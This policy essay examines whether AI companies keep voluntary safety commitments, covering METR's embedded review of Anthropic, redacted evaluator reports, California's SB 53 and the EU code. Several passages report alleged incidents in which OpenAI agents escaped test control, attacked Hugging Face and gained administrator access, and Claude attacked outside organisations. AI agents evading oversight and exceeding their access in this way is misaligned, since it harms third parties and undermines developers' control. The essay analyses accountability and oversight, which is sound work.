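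Journalists had reached similar conclusions about the commitments. In July 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, rewards for outsiders and public reporting. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still thought the commitments were a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than a law and let policymakers see a prototype of a rule before making it binding.

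### A safety framework tested from inside

The safety frameworks at the centre of the Seoul commitments are harder to check with public documents. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework and whether its thresholds are clear. But the company usually holds the test results that show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it also decides whether that has happened. If it decides too late, outsiders may never find out.

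METR's examination of Anthropic in 2026 is a rare case in which outsiders could check such a decision. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for when AI greatly speeds up AI research. In August, the company published a risk report that discussed how close that point was. It also gave METR a more detailed private version and a great deal of other internal data.

The two versions gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's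 main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was literally consistent with the central estimate, and Anthropic gave METR the document that exposed the problem, which a company trying to hide its progress would be unlikely to do. But someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought the true value might already be higher. The scoring method used for the White House commitments would count a risk report like this as evidence of openness, however carefully it was worded.

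METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, so it did not concede that the July models had crossed the threshold.

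The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, though Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway as its models improved. The episode also shows how much room a threshold can leave for interpretation, since METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence and still differed on whether the July models might have crossed it.

### How certain METR could be

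METR published its wider findings on the same day. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that between August and October 2026, a small team studied Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the METR staff involved thought the company was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and answers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

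The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Real research also involves many problems without a clear answer, and progress on those may be slower. Public accounts of a finding can omit these limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before, a broader claim than METR's estimate for well-specified tasks.

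The wide range also affects how to judge the August report. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, METR can't show that Anthropic was wrong to put it below two. METR argued that the public wording revealed less than it could have about the company's own estimate, and that argument would hold even if the true figure were 1.5.

### What companies can remove or delay

Readers can't fully check METR's findings, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

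That is a plausible reason, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help anyone trying to do the same. But a company would also want to withhold those details for purely commercial reasons, and a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell the two motives apart. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

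METR had much more access than outsiders had when they scored the White House commitments. It could compare a public report with a private one, which would have been impossible using company websites alone. But it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied partly on data the company had selected or prepared.

While that assessment was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

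The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank can't send its examiners away if it dislikes their findings, because they have a legal right to be there, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. The extent of the redactions will also matter a great deal, given how much the company removed from the November assessment.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

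Having four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on any one assessor's judgement and gives outsiders a chance to compare the assessors' conclusions. But the agreed scope could matter more than the redactions, because a redaction leaves a visible gap that an assessor may be able to describe, while a subject outside the scope may produce no finding to redact. Delays are also a risk. If a company releases a model while a critical report on it is awaiting publication, the report can no longer help customers or regulators decide whether the release was wise.

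## Whether the earlier record applies to frontier AI

Earlier industry codes resemble some AI commitments more than others. Publishing a safety framework is much like posting a privacy policy on a website in 1999. A company that promises to stop work on a model while rivals carry on is committing to far more than any of the earlier codes required. California and the EU have also made parts of these AI commitments legally enforceable, which changes who can punish a company for breaking them.

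### Why the record might carry over

Many AI promises are as vague as the earlier codes were. Wang and colleagues warn that signing them can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Soon after the first seven companies signed, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had agreed to test their models for dangers but had not agreed how the results should affect the decision to release a model.

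Competition makes vague wording more harmful. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) draws on Ian Maitland's 1985 argument about why even well-meaning companies do too little. No company can be sure that its rivals will interpret a shared promise as strictly as it does, and it falls behind if they don't. Each company therefore does less than it would if it could trust the others. An AI company that spends an extra month testing a model risks falling behind in the same way.

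Companies also still supply most of the evidence about themselves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI had given assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, hundreds of agents running on such models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

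These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. But if a company can fail to notice for days that its own agents have escaped, it can report honestly on safety and still be wrong. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain those models.

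Political attention might fade too, as it did for online privacy after 2001. The companies that signed commitments in 2023 intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance in the meantime. For now, attention is still growing. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the investigation of OpenAI and a broader effort to monitor whether AI companies comply with state law.

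### Why AI might be different

Cusumano and colleagues expect self-regulation to work best when an industry has a few similar firms, compliance is affordable and the threat of a law is credible. They chose cases that looked instructive, so these conditions are informed but untested suggestions. For example, they contrast the nuclear and chemical industries. Analysts credit the nuclear safety body's success partly to a small industry whose firms had similar businesses and could rein in outliers. The chemical industry had many small firms with little stake in the industry's overall reputation.

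Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear industry in number of companies, since only six signed the White House accord, but their businesses differ. Nvidia mainly sells chips, Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models. None of the six is Chinese, so developers outside the accord could gain from any delay it causes.

Internet companies have co-operated well on a few kinds of harm. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube built a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that when one company identified an item, the others could block it. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 fingerprints. Cusumano and colleagues attribute this success to the threat of a European law and to near-universal agreement that the material should be removed. Most people would probably agree just as readily that AI should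 not help anyone build a biological weapon.

But the database didn't require companies to hold back their main product. Cusumano and colleagues quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who suggests that public pressure may lead platforms to stop competing on things that are "not core" to their business. Blocking terrorist videos isn't core to a platform's business, but improving models quickly is core to an AI company's.

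AI companies may also fear the harm itself. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access. A serious accident at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them. But a company will take more risk than is good for the public if outsiders bear most of the damage, as Hugging Face did in July.

Staff can reveal things that no outside test would find, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook, and AI staff have already spoken out. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Investors are a less certain check because, although they would lose money in a disaster, they also want growth. They may still make companies more careful about what they claim. Anthropic used a filing for its stock market listing, where a false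 statement can bring legal penalties, to announce that it had met its early warning threshold.

Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, an arrangement no trade body secured for privacy or loot boxes. But these evaluators depend on the companies' permission and can't impose penalties.

Business partners can quickly force a company to change its practices. In December 2020, after a New York Times article about abuse videos on Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard announced they would stop processing payments on the site. Within days, Pornhub had deleted almost 9 million of its 13.5 million videos. A cloud provider could put similar pressure on an AI company, but the largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop AI models themselves and have invested in other developers.

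### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes companies keep some promises that they write themselves. It was signed on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

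The law built on a voluntary practice. Legislators noted in it that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Companies that already published frameworks could gain from a law requiring their rivals to do the same. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two trade bodies as opponents. Three other trade bodies would support the bill, or at least drop their opposition, only if it were changed.

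Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them. A court case could still hurt a company more than the fine, because it would expose evidence and worry customers.

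Two of the law's definitions leave significant gaps. The framework has to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a company that built an equally dangerous model more efficiently could leave it out. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to this definition by January 2027. The law also requires companies to report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Companies might therefore not have to report an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

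California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that predate SB 53. The claim that OpenAI misled the public resembles an FTC deception case, so a company's public assurances can create legal risk even where SB 53 requires nothing. SB 53 itself bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

### The EU's code and the power to fine

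In the EU, the legal duty came before the code. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to be open about how the models work and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives a detailed way to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, much like a platform outside the disinformation code. Meta declined to sign when the code came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

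The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The investigations would concern the attack on Hugging Face and attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three other organisations. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

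An investigation would have to address the Act's exemption for research, because both companies' models attacked outsiders during tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. California's law is clearer about internal use. It requires a framework to cover the company's own use of its models, and large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from that use.

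The two systems treat the main commitments differently:

| Commitment | California's SB 53 | EU code, for signatories | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Write one and send it to the Commission | How strict to make it |
| Hire an outside auditor | Describe any use of outside assessors | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Whom to hire, and much of the scope |
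| Secure model weights | Describe its security practices | Set a security goal and meet it | How much security is enough |
| Pause at a risk threshold | Only if its own framework promises this | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Which risks are acceptable |

### India's preference for voluntary commitments

India's government has favoured a lighter approach. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the government wanted to encourage organisations "to follow good practices voluntarily", and the IT ministry's report of January 2025 recommended voluntary commitments. Mohanty, who interviewed more than a dozen experts, explains that officials fear strict rules would hold back economic growth. They are also watching how well self-regulation works and would bring in binding rules if it failed, so companies still face some threat of regulation.

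Mohanty wants the government to reward companies that take part, for instance by making the commitments a condition of public contracts and AI grants. This would give a company something to lose by breaking its commitments, even without a fine. He also wants officials to help write the commitments, partly to stop a few dominant companies from controlling the process. Mohanty used to lead public policy for Google in India and discloses that he advises organisations that could benefit from his findings.

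He argues for voluntary commitments, but he expects chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to need binding rules. These threats are among the main dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. In 2025, before AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, he wrote that superintelligence might need no regulation yet because there was no tangible evidence of harm. Civil-society groups in India doubt that voluntary commitments will change harmful behaviour at all without binding rules.

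### Publishing a safety framework

Outsiders can count published frameworks as easily as the FTC counted privacy notices, but they can rarely tell whether a company follows its own. SB 53 helps somewhat. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a promise. Employees responsible for assessing serious risks can also report a breach to the Attorney General, and the law bars the company from retaliating.

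An AI company can publish a framework without falling far behind its competitors, but following a strict one could put it at a serious disadvantage. A company that has to obey its own rules therefore has a reason to write rules it can easily keep. LinkedIn dropped commitments under the EU disinformation code partly because of audits, and SB 53 could similarly lead AI companies to commit to less.

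### Hiring an outside auditor

Outsiders can easily see whether a company has an auditor, but not how thorough the audit is. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest that TRUSTe had when websites paid it for privacy seals.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have made audits compulsory, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* mentions a compulsory "kill switch" for some AI among the other early proposals that were dropped.

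Under the White House accord, six companies should each engage an auditor by the end of 2026, about three years before the Californian draft would have required one. There may not yet be enough qualified auditors who are independent of the companies. The White House can criticise a company that misses the date, but the accord provides no penalty. The FTC might act if a company falsely told customers that it had passed an audit.

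An audit is fairly cheap for companies of this size and need not delay a release unless the auditor finds something the company has to fix. The companies' main worry is probably confidentiality, because an auditor learns how they build their models.

### Securing model weights

A company can break a promise to secure its model weights without outsiders noticing. Even if the weights are stolen, the thieves have no reason to announce it, and the company may not detect the theft. Compliance with the online advertising industry's data security rules was just as hard to check from outside.

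California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects unreleased model weights but sets no minimum standard. The company has to report a theft of those weights to the state as a safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. In the EU, the Commission could question a company about weak security before a theft, but it would need the company's records to do so.

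Companies want to protect their model weights anyway, because a thief could give a rival years of expensive work. But they have little reason to spend more on security than it saves them. Suppose a $500 million security upgrade would cut the chance of a theft by 5 percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The upgrade would save the company only $100 million on average, so the company has little reason to buy it. Including everyone else's losses, it would save $1.1 billion on average, more than twice its cost. Tight security can also slow research, which makes it harder to justify when companies are racing each other.

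The promise means less for companies that publish their model weights, because they have nothing left to secure and can't take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Ee and O'Brien point out that the 2023 commitments allowed companies to release weights "only when intended" but did not specify how they should decide.

### Pausing when a model becomes too dangerous

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether it has stopped training one or using it internally. They may also not know that the model has reached the threshold for a pause. An evaluator inside the company has the best chance of noticing a breach, and can report it publicly if the company lets it publish its findings.

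Under SB 53, California could sue a company that ignored a pause promised in its own framework. But the law would allow the company to change the framework first, as long as it was honest and published its reasons within 30 days. In the EU, signatories to the safety chapter agree to go ahead only if they judge a model's risks acceptable, and the Commission can challenge that judgement.

A pause could easily cost a company more than the maximum EU fine for not pausing, which equals about 11 days of its sales. The company can keep selling its older models during a pause, so it doesn't lose all its revenue, but customers who move to a better rival may not come back. Cusumano and colleagues expect companies to fight a rule rather than regulate themselves when compliance is very expensive, and the pause is the commitment that best fits this description.

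A pause by one company may also do little good. If a rival builds the same dangerous model a month later, the pause has delayed the danger by only a month, and the company that paused has lost customers. A company might therefore promise to pause only if its competitors do too, much as TikTok made its remaining fact-checking promises conditional on what similar services did. If every company made that promise, each could wait for the others to pause first.

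A joint pause would address this problem but might breach competition law. Ee and O'Brien mention earlier concerns that this law could limit co-operation on AI safety, and an agreement among rivals to delay their products carries more legal risk than sharing information about dangers. Governments could reduce that risk by approving or ordering a joint pause. They would still need a way to check that every company had stopped, including those in other countries.
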